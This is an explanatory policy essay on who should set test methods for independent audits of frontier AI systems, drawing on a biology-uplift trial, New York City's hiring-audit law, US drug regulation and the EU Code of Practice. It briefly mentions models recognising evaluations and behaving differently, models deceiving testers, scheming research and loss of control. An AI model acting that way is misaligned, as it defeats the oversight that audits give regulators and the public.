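# Who should set the methods for independent audits of frontier AI systems

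## What an audit of a frontier AI system has to decide

In an audit of a frontier AI system, outsiders examine one of the most capable AI models, or the company that built it, against a stated standard. People usually compare such audits to audits of company accounts, in which an accounting firm checks a corporation's figures and stakes its reputation on the result. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that lawmakers in Illinois, California and Virginia passed measures in 2026 to bring about such audits. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits nationally, though Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that none has become law.

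Unlike accountants, auditors of AI have few settled rules to work from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, concedes in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities do not yet exist. Someone therefore has to choose the method, and people disagree about who that should be. The choice covers what to test, on whom, what to compare the results with, and which result counts as a pass.

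### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws need a more precise definition, so lawmakers in California and New York set a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's definition covers models that are trained on a broad set of data and can perform a wide range of tasks. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run.

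The company that trains such a model is the developer. New York reserves its heavier duties for developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Computation and revenue are fairly easy to count, but they determine only which companies a law covers, not what an auditor should look for.

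An evaluation is a test or experiment that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' own evaluations typically concern three dangers: automated cyberattacks, AI research that a model carries out by itself, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An evaluation's test design is the set of choices behind it, from the threat the testers have in mind to the pass mark. One choice is elicitation, which is how hard testers try to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Another is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did too little to bring it out.

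An audit is an outside party's examination of a developer or a model against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. It may include many evaluations or none. For example, an auditor can read internal records and interview staff to find out whether a company followed its own rules, without testing anything. When a developer's staff test their own model, that is an evaluation but not an audit, because they are not an outside party.

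The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Under most frameworks, the developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Three activities under one name

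People use the word "audit" for at least three activities, and a method that suits one of them may be useless for another.

One kind of audit checks whether a company has complied with a law, such as whether it published a safety framework or reported a serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. Much of the evidence is in documents. The work is harder under a law like the Illinois statute, which requires annual audits and obliges developers to follow their own frameworks, because the auditor must then judge whether the company did the testing it promised. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines this kind of review, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its framework. A developer whose framework demands little could pass such a review even if its model is dangerous.

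An audit can instead check a developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum calls this confirmation and describes three ways of doing it. In replication testing, outsiders rerun the developer's tests, often only those whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. This can expose coding errors, flawed scoring and results that change with small differences in wording. In a methodology review, experts study a test's design without running it. They ask, for example, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. This misses errors that arise only when the test runs. A holistic review follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for gaps such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof of safety.

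In all three, the auditor starts from the developer's design. An auditor can instead test the model afresh, without relying on that design. The Forum calls this robustness, a term that covers both assessors who apply their own methods and adversarial testers who try to break a model's safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum names METR, which measures how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming. Governments also do this work. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a public body that designs and runs its own evaluations, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has founded a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems independently.

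The Forum adds another function, supplementation, in which outside specialists contribute expertise or labor to a developer's internal tests. This may be useful, but it is not an audit, because the specialists help produce the evidence rather than judge it.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model falls just short of the framework's threshold for autonomous AI research. A compliance auditor would check whether the company ran the test before release, as its framework required. An auditor verifying the company's claims would rerun the test to see whether the score was the same. An auditor doing independent testing would build new tasks, perhaps with a better harness, and might find that the model clears the threshold easily. All three could do their work well, but a reader who saw only the word "audited" would not know which kind of audit had been done. For this reason, *Frontier AI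 Auditing (2026)*, which argues for combining the verification of claims with evaluation against standards, proposes assurance levels that grade how much confidence an audit can support, given its access, depth and duration.

The Forum represents companies that would be audited, and its report does not cover legal compliance. Its distinction between confirming and running new tests is still useful because it separates audits where the developer has already chosen most of the method from audits where the choice is still open.

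### How specific, and how independent

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, classifies assessments by scope and independence rather than by activity. Scope has four levels, from broad to narrow. An exploratory assessment looks for harms without a fixed list, a structured one works through a list of harms, a focused one studies a single harm in depth by several methods, and a specific one measures a defined quantity against a benchmark or requirement. Bogen grades independence as low, medium or high according to how much control the company has over the systems examined, the questions asked and the publication of the findings.

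New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a highly specific independent audit. The auditor must compute an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool passes 30% of applicants in one group and 50% in the most favoured group, the first group's ratio is 0.6. In her talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen rates this design as excellent for comparing companies but poor at finding new forms of discrimination. Results are comparable because each audit measures the same thing in the same way. She contrasts this design with the open-ended testing that developers do before release, in which company staff search widely for problems but answer to the company.

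Greater independence usually has a drawback. An outsider with no contract may speak freely but lack access to the systems and records needed to check a claim. Bogen concludes that no single position on the two axes serves every purpose, so whoever orders an audit should decide its goal before its method.

Even an audit with a narrow goal can lead to disputes over method. Bogen recounts a case in which an outside monitor examined whether the lending company Upstart's credit model was fair, and specifically whether another model could treat groups more equally while predicting just as accurately. Upstart and the monitor agreed on the subject, the data and the need for a measurement, but they reached an impasse over "the appropriate and legally required methodology". Their disagreement was essentially about how to handle statistical uncertainty.

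### One experiment taken apart

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an experiment that shows how much such choices can matter. It addressed the worry that large language models (LLMs), the systems that power chatbots, could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests, but nobody knew how far that carries over to laboratory work.

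The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use LLMs and the internet, and the 76 in the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks, none of which involved a dangerous organism. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.

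Hong and colleagues were doing research, not an audit, but an auditor who wanted to know whether a model gives novices dangerous help would have to make all the same choices.

The researchers designed the trial around the threat of a beginner working without expert help, so they chose participants with little experience. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. The researchers point out that a trial with trained biologists might have found a different effect, because trained biologists can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could not measure any help that a model gives with those tasks.

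The only elicitation in this trial was four hours of training in how to use LLMs. After the training, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although the models could read images. An auditor looking for the worst case would have chosen experienced users or built a harness for them. It is uncertain whether that would have changed the results much, because on the only task with enough successes to analyse, heavier users did no better than light ones.

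The comparison group could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. This design is suited to measuring what LLMs add to sources already available. The models would probably have looked more helpful if the comparison group had had no internet access, because participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A regulator might prefer to compare a new model with its predecessor, which would show what the new release adds but not what earlier releases had already contributed.

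The researchers chose a demanding main outcome, which gave no credit for completing two tasks out of three. If they had used the individual tasks instead, the report would have opened with a higher success rate for the LLM group on four of the five, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. If they had counted the steps completed within tasks, the LLM group would have been ahead at 21 of 22. The researchers also lowered the pass mark for one core task after the sessions had ended, because limited supplies had made the original too strict. They did this before they knew who was in which group, which guards against adjusting the mark to get a preferred answer. Bogen advises defining the worrying result before the test begins. Hong and colleagues tried to do this, but they misjudged what was achievable in the laboratory.

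The researchers also misjudged how many participants they needed. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, in which case about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference (the trial's statistical power). But so few people succeeded in either group that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if LLMs had doubled the odds of success.

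Participants could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The result therefore shows what the leading models of mid-2025 could do together without those filters. It does not measure any one developer's model, or a product as the public uses it. An audit of a single developer would have to choose one model and decide whether to leave its safeguards on. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a worst case, because models and users' skill with them are changing fast.

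The analysis required further choices, including whose results to count. On one task, 68.8% of all participants in the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, with a p-value of 0.059. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if LLMs made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value was 0.025. The result is therefore significant only if the analyst leaves out the people who dropped away. Counting everyone preserves the balance that random assignment created, while counting only those who stayed better approximates what a determined person could do.

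Two more conventions affect how to interpret that 0.025. First, the researchers tested only for an improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the figure to about 0.05, since the two groups of attenders were equal in size. Second, they did not correct for testing four tasks separately. The simplest correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the result would then not be significant. Hong and colleagues give reasons for both decisions and registered the one-sided test in advance, so neither was improper, but another competent analyst could have decided otherwise.

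The pooled estimate is 1.4, but under the model there is a 95% probability that the value lies between 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) and 2.62 (more than a 2.5-fold increase).

Suppose a law had made this trial a condition for releasing the models. They would pass under a rule that fails models if they raise the main outcome by a statistically significant amount. They would fail under a rule that requires the developer to show that the models do not double a novice's chance of success at a typical task, because the range extends beyond 2. The first rule also favours a developer who recruits few people, because a small trial seldom yields a significant result, while the second favours one who recruits many. Recruiting few people on purpose would be gaming, which means improving an audit result without improving what the audit is meant to measure. Some models may also recognise that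 they are being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

### Who could make each choice

Several groups shaped the method of this trial. The researchers designed it, an ethics board approved the protocol and its amendments, and the statistical plan drew on international guidance for drug trials. Biosecurity and virology specialists gave advice, as did the funders. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Audits of frontier models could divide the work similarly, and the dispute is over who should make the final decisions.

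There are four main positions:

- The legislature should write the test design into the law itself, so that every developer faces the same test.
- A regulator should set the methods under a broader law and revise them as the technology changes.
- Auditors should choose their own methods, as professionals who answer for their conclusions.
- Auditors should propose methods and the state should approve them, usually by licensing or designating private auditors known as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

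The table sets out how each body could make the choices that came up in the trial. The entries are possibilities and do not describe existing law.

| Choice | Legislature | Regulator | Standards body | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Names the harms in the statute | Issues threat scenarios and updates them | Publishes a common list of harms | Selects the scenarios it finds most pressing | Names the risks in its safety framework |
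| Participants and tasks | Requires tests with human novices | Specifies skill levels and types of task | Maintains a shared set of tasks | Recruits people and builds tasks | Supplies its existing tests |
| Comparison group | Defines harm as help beyond public sources | Requires an internet-only group | Sets a default comparison | Decides for each test | Compares with its previous model |
| Elicitation and harness | Requires a serious effort to draw out ability | Sets a minimum of effort and tools | Describes good practice | Builds its own harness | Provides its best harness |
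| Outcome and pass mark | Writes a threshold into law | Sets a threshold by rule | Recommends measures and scoring | Judges whether the evidence suffices | Sets thresholds in its framework |
| Sample size | Fixes a minimum number | Requires a minimum statistical power | Gives a formula | Calculates it for each test | Limits it through budget and time |
| Model version and access | Grants a right of access | Specifies which version, with or without safeguards | Defines levels of access | Requests what it needs | Decides what to hand over |
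| Analysis | Names a statistical test | Requires a plan registered in advance | Publishes statistical guidance | Chooses and defends the analysis | Analyses its own data for others to check |

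## The case for writing the test design into law

A legislature can write the test into law by specifying which abilities to measure, what to compare them with, and which result counts as a failure. Every developer would then face the same test, and no auditor or official could change it without a new vote by the legislature. The argument for this is that some choices in test design are not technical.

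On the same data from the biology trial, the models would pass under a rule that demands proof of harm and fail under a rule that demands proof of safety. A statistician can calculate what each rule implies but has no special authority to choose between them. The choice determines whether the public or the company carries the risk while the evidence is unclear. Democracies usually leave such decisions to people whom voters can remove, but an auditing firm that sets the pass mark makes the decision without answering to voters.

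A common test also treats companies alike. When each developer writes its own safety framework, a cautious company can fail the strict threshold it set for itself while a careless rival passes an easier one with a more dangerous model. A threshold set in law would no longer penalize companies for being cautious.

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected public comments on AI audits for a report on accountability. One chapter, *Required Evaluations* (2024), records the objection that mandatory audits burden small businesses most, and one business group put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. That objection matters less for frontier developers, at least where a law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. Other commenters opposed mandatory audits because no accepted standards existed. A statute could set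 a standard, but if lawmakers act before experts agree, they may write a bad test into law.

A fixed design also leaves a developer less to bargain over. If a statute had specified the calculation, Upstart and its monitor might have avoided their impasse over method. NTIA cites a civil-society report expressing distrust of any scheme that "outsources key aspects of the process to industry". One commenter warned that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favour lax audits.

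When lawmakers set the test, however, some of the bargaining moves to the drafting of the law. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite earlier research on New York City's hiring-software law, which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools covered. Lobbying also helped to keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the required audits. Still, lobbying over a general rule usually happens before anyone knows which product will fail, whereas a developer negotiating with its auditor may already have seen the results.

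The remaining argument is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before the state punishes them for breaking it. A developer told only to test "adequately" cannot be sure in advance that its test will satisfy a court.

### Do penalties require a fixed test?

Supporters of this argument can point to a comment from ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, in another chapter of the same report, NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024). In NTIA's summary, ForHumanity said that an AI audit should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are.

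An auditor who certifies that a developer's trial had at least 75 people in each group is making a factual claim, which a list of participants can support in court. If the auditor instead certifies that the model is acceptably safe, a court may have to decide after a disaster whether that judgement was reasonable. Auditors who face that prospect may refuse the work, charge heavily for it or hedge every conclusion.

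But the comment supports less than it seems to, because it concerns auditors' liability rather than penalties for developers and is only one commenter's view. NTIA did not adopt it as a requirement. The agency accepted that an audit may have to weigh many factors where no consensus standard exists, and it asked auditors to disclose their scope and method in either case. Its list of audit questions includes whether a system has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree", which an auditor cannot determine by counting.

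A yes-or-no question can also come from a regulator or a standards body instead of a legislature. American courts have long accepted this division of labour. Sohoni (2013) argues in *Notice and the New Deal* that the constitutional doctrine of notice changed during the 1930s to tolerate less clarity in the law. In 1973 a federal appeals court considered a statute that required drug makers to follow "current good manufacturing practice". The manufacturer argued that the phrase was too vague to enforce. According to a case summary, PastPaperHero's *United States v. An Article of Drug … White Quadrisect*, the court disagreed, partly because the regulator's detailed rules set out what the manufacturer had to do.

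So legal certainty is a good reason to publish criteria before anyone can break them, but it does not show that the criteria must be in the statute. Certainty also does not make a criterion useful. Whether a developer ran the test is a clear yes-or-no question, for example, but the developer can truthfully answer yes after running a very poor test.

### New York City's formula

The main state laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois, do not prescribe the design of tests, such as the participants, comparison group or pass mark. Those states therefore have no record of how a statutory test for frontier models works in practice. The nearest precedent within AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software.

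New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations substantially assist or replace human discretion in employment decisions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, rather than the council, worked out the arithmetic in rules it issued in April 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays. Even this leading example of a prescribed method therefore combines a statute with a regulator's formula.

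The formula gives the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *The Rules of the City of New York* defines the selection rate as the number of people in a group who move forward divided by the number who applied. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 40 of the men and 24 of the women, the rates are 40% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.60.

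Some tools score every candidate instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates a group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate in the same way.

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. A ratio of 0.60 would attract their attention, but it would not breach New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish the ratio and sets no minimum.

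### What the formula leaves unmeasured

The formula does not account for chance. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is again 0.60, although the gap is now only two people and could easily be luck. The rules offer only a crude remedy for small groups. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5 2023*, an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but those left out are often members of Indigenous groups.

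The scoring rate can miss discrimination altogether. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published audit shows a perfect ratio of 1, even if the employer then interviews only the top 20 candidates and 18 of them are men. In that case, 18% of the men and 2% of the women get interviews, a ratio of about 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law's measures because employers set their own cut-offs, which may have nothing to do with the median.

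Many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the figures left out some applicants because such details were missing. The researchers calculated how far the missing people could move the result. If x applicants are of unknown group, the lowest possible selection rate for a group comes from assuming that all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all. The highest comes from assuming that all x belong to it and all advanced:

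selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

In the example of the 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 16% (24 of 150), if none of the 50 were selected, to about 49% (74 of 150), if all were. With the men's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.40 or as high as 1.23, which would favour women. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

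The formula does not specify which data to use, either. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may even exclude certain periods if it discloses this. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring. When there are too few real records, auditors may also use "test data", which the rules define only as data that is not historical. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results reveal nothing about the tool even if the arithmetic is correct.

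Auditors had trouble even with the arithmetic. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A statutory design for a laboratory trial with human participants would need a good deal of explanation, given how much confusion such a simple formula caused.

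A fair hiring tool may still be bad at choosing candidates. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes an audit of the hiring company Pymetrics, whose algorithm selected men and women, and people of different racial groups, at roughly equal rates. The audit did not establish that the algorithm chose the best candidates, and the city's formula does not address that question either.

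### Who complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined what employers had posted by about five months after the law took effect. They trained 155 students to search as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 391 employers in the sample, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice that the law requires for candidates. They sampled mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

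Audits were missing for about 95% of employers, but outsiders cannot tell whether each employer ignored the law, decided it was exempt or had no tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each company judges its own case. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

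The reports that did appear looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The researchers doubt that this means hiring tools are mostly fair. Employers with bad results may have kept them private. In a companion study, auditors estimated that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a published ratio of 0.60 could help a plaintiff win a much larger discrimination case. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid results for this reason, but the evidence is consistent with it.

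The results are less favorable in a later, larger collection. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues had gathered by November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can report dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department had examined 32 published audits and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones in the same set. The department did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's own technology office. Enforcement depended on complaints,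 but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to make one, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Whether the method or the enforcement failed

If the city had enforced the law perfectly, every covered employer would have published its ratios, good or bad, and the 17 potential violations would have been found sooner. But the audits would still have ignored age and disability, and the scoring rate would still have used a median that no employer had chosen. These faults come from the prescribed method. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to breaches of the rules.

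Even if the city had written a perfect formula, the hotline would have lost the same calls with the same enforcement. The department overlooked missing figures, so it would probably have overlooked better ones too.

The low number of published audits belongs in neither category. It stems largely from the definition of a covered tool and from the decision to require disclosure without protecting those who disclose. Lawmakers could avoid the first problem more easily for frontier models than for hiring software, because criteria based on computing power and revenue leave a company less room to argue that a law does not apply to it. There are also few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them without waiting for complaints.

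The record offers some support for detailed rules. The Comptroller's staff could recount the violations, finding 17 where the department had found one, because the city had written down what an audit must contain. If the city had only required companies to audit "appropriately", the staff and the department would have had a difference of opinion.

### The drug law of 1962

US drug law is much less specific. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred companies from selling a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and required the agency to refuse approval without "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defined such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which those experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The definition does not specify the number of patients, the choice of comparison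 group or a statistical threshold.

FDA supplied the details in regulations that recognise five kinds of comparison: a placebo, a different dose, no treatment, another active treatment, and past patients. The regulations set no general order of preference, because a comparison that suits a headache remedy may be unethical for a fatal disease. FDA's advice continues to change, although its 2019 draft guidance and the revised draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), both use the words "adequate and well-controlled". The 2019 draft listed two well-controlled trials as the first way to meet the standard, while the revised draft begins with one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

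The law's vague standard could have been weak, and it was tested at once because it also applied to drugs that FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Their makers had two years before the agency could remove a drug for lack of evidence that it worked. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* gives the figures for the review. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts each. Over three years the panels judged about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed and rated 40% of the uses as less than effective. After further trials, hearings and lawsuits, FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work.

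Companies lost their products under this standard. In a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case, the maker of drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid had submitted no adequate and well-controlled investigations, and FDA had withdrawn approval of the drugs. A legal standard can evidently have severe consequences even if the statute does not specify the test design.

FDA did take a long time, having completed 98% of the review by 1984, 22 years after the law passed. Its *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* still lists a few proceedings without a final decision, and those drugs may stay on sale in the meantime. More exact criteria helped shorten some disputes. As LexPlug's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. Case Brief* explains, the Supreme Court held in 1973 that an agency may deny a full hearing to a company whose evidence plainly fails the agency's published standards. But the regulator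 wrote those standards, and it is hard to see how Congress could have written one test design for 16,000 uses.

Drug trials are an imperfect model for AI testing because the incentives differ. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, so it has good reason to recruit enough patients and measure carefully. A developer that tests for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing, and a small or careless test will often miss abilities that are present. The "adequate and well-controlled" standard would therefore demand less of AI developers unless the law also required them to show that a danger is absent, not just that a test failed to detect it.

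That burden of proof is the part of a test design that most belongs in statute, because it expresses how much risk the public will accept and, unlike a list of tasks, would not go out of date with the next model. A legislature could add a few similar requirements, such as a suitable comparison group, an analysis plan written before the results are known, and a minimum period of access for outside testers. One paper cited by NTIA suggests that regulation could require such an access period. The case for putting exact tasks and scoring formulas in the statute is much weaker, because they need frequent revision and a developer that knows them in advance can prepare for them, as some carmakers did for emissions tests.

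## The case for methods set by a regulator

A regulator can revise a test without waiting for a new statute, as the FDA has done with its advice on drug trials. If a legislature decides how much risk the public will accept, an agency could set the tasks, comparison groups and scoring rules, and replace them when new models make them obsolete.

A regulator answers to the public less directly than a legislature does, but more directly than an auditing firm, which answers mainly to the client that pays it. Legislators can question the regulator's officials and cut its budget, and courts can overturn its decisions.

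A regulator can also see results from every developer. Suppose four companies each ran a trial like Hong and colleagues' biology experiment, with the same 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Each company could truthfully report that it had found nothing. If all four had followed the same protocol, a regulator could pool their data, which by a rough calculation would raise the chance of detecting the effect above 80%. The pooled figure would be an average, so it could hide one model that was worse than the rest, but it would still give the public more information than four inconclusive reports.

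A public body can keep its test questions secret, so that developers cannot train their models on them. It may also be able to use classified information. A private evaluator has to rely on published sources to learn where most would-be attackers fail when making a weapon, while an intelligence agency may know from real cases. The agency could share this with regulatory staff who have security clearances, and they could build a test around that step and publish only the conclusion. This advantage is weaker in the EU, because its executive, the European Commission, has no intelligence agency and depends largely on what member states share.

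The European Commission has broad legal powers over frontier developers under the AI Act, which it enforces through its AI Office.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's legal category for the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The article does not name any protocol.

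The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that it meets the duties the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. A harmonised standard could make a test method close to binding without a new law. Committees of technical experts, often from industry, would write the standard, rather than officials.

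Until such a standard exists, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice. A developer that uses neither must satisfy the Commission that it complies by other means. Europe's work on AI standards has run late, so the details are currently in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

Independent experts, not officials, drafted the Code's safety chapter over several rounds, with comments from developers and civil society, according to their foreword, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

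A company that signs the Code starts by writing a safety framework. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks the model could pose, including four that the Code names for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios for how each harm might happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process.

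The company also sets the criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify them in its framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Since the company may confirm the framework as late as two weeks before release, officials could have only about a week to read it before the model is on sale.

The Code is more demanding about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires testers to use methods that are at least state of the art and match what likely attackers could do, and to minimise the chance that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them. The Code suggests giving the model more computing time, better tools and further training. It is debatable whether the biology trial would meet this standard, because its participants were a fair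 match for novice attackers but had little training in using the models.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out key performance indicators, which would have set numerical targets, and tightens reporting duties instead. It also warns companies not to expect indicators in the final version. Europe has therefore standardised the procedure far more than the tests. Two companies could follow the Code in good faith and still choose different tasks, comparison groups and pass marks.

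### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess their models, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if the model is already proven to be about as safe as a comparable one, or if the company cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

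The first exception requires a comparison with a model that has already met the Code's requirements. According to an encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a minor update. The exception should seldom help a company whose new model is much more capable than earlier ones, because the scores will differ. But a model can match an older one on the usual benchmarks and still have a dangerous ability that they do not measure, and an outside evaluator might have found it.

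The second exception depends on how many qualified evaluators there are. If the AI Office sets strict qualification standards, fewer evaluators will meet them, and more companies will be able to say that they could not find one. Companies will find evaluators easily if the standards are loose, but may learn little from those evaluators.

The AI Office is working on a standard for evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and in October it published a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Such a system would move Europe towards approving evaluators rather than setting their methods. A US federal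 draft on licensed auditors takes this approach further.

The Code also requires developers to give appointed evaluators adequate access. Its examples include access to the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Such access makes an evaluator less likely to miss or overestimate a dangerous ability. But the Code does not specify how much access is enough in a particular case, so the developer and evaluator have to negotiate it.

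These are tests of the model rather than audits of the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that signatories must assign someone to check their risk management and report to the board. The company may choose an employee or an outsider for this role. A developer could therefore comply with the Code without any outsider examining whether it follows its own framework.

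### The Commission as tester

The Commission can check a developer's evidence for itself. It can begin by requesting documents under Article 91, and the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

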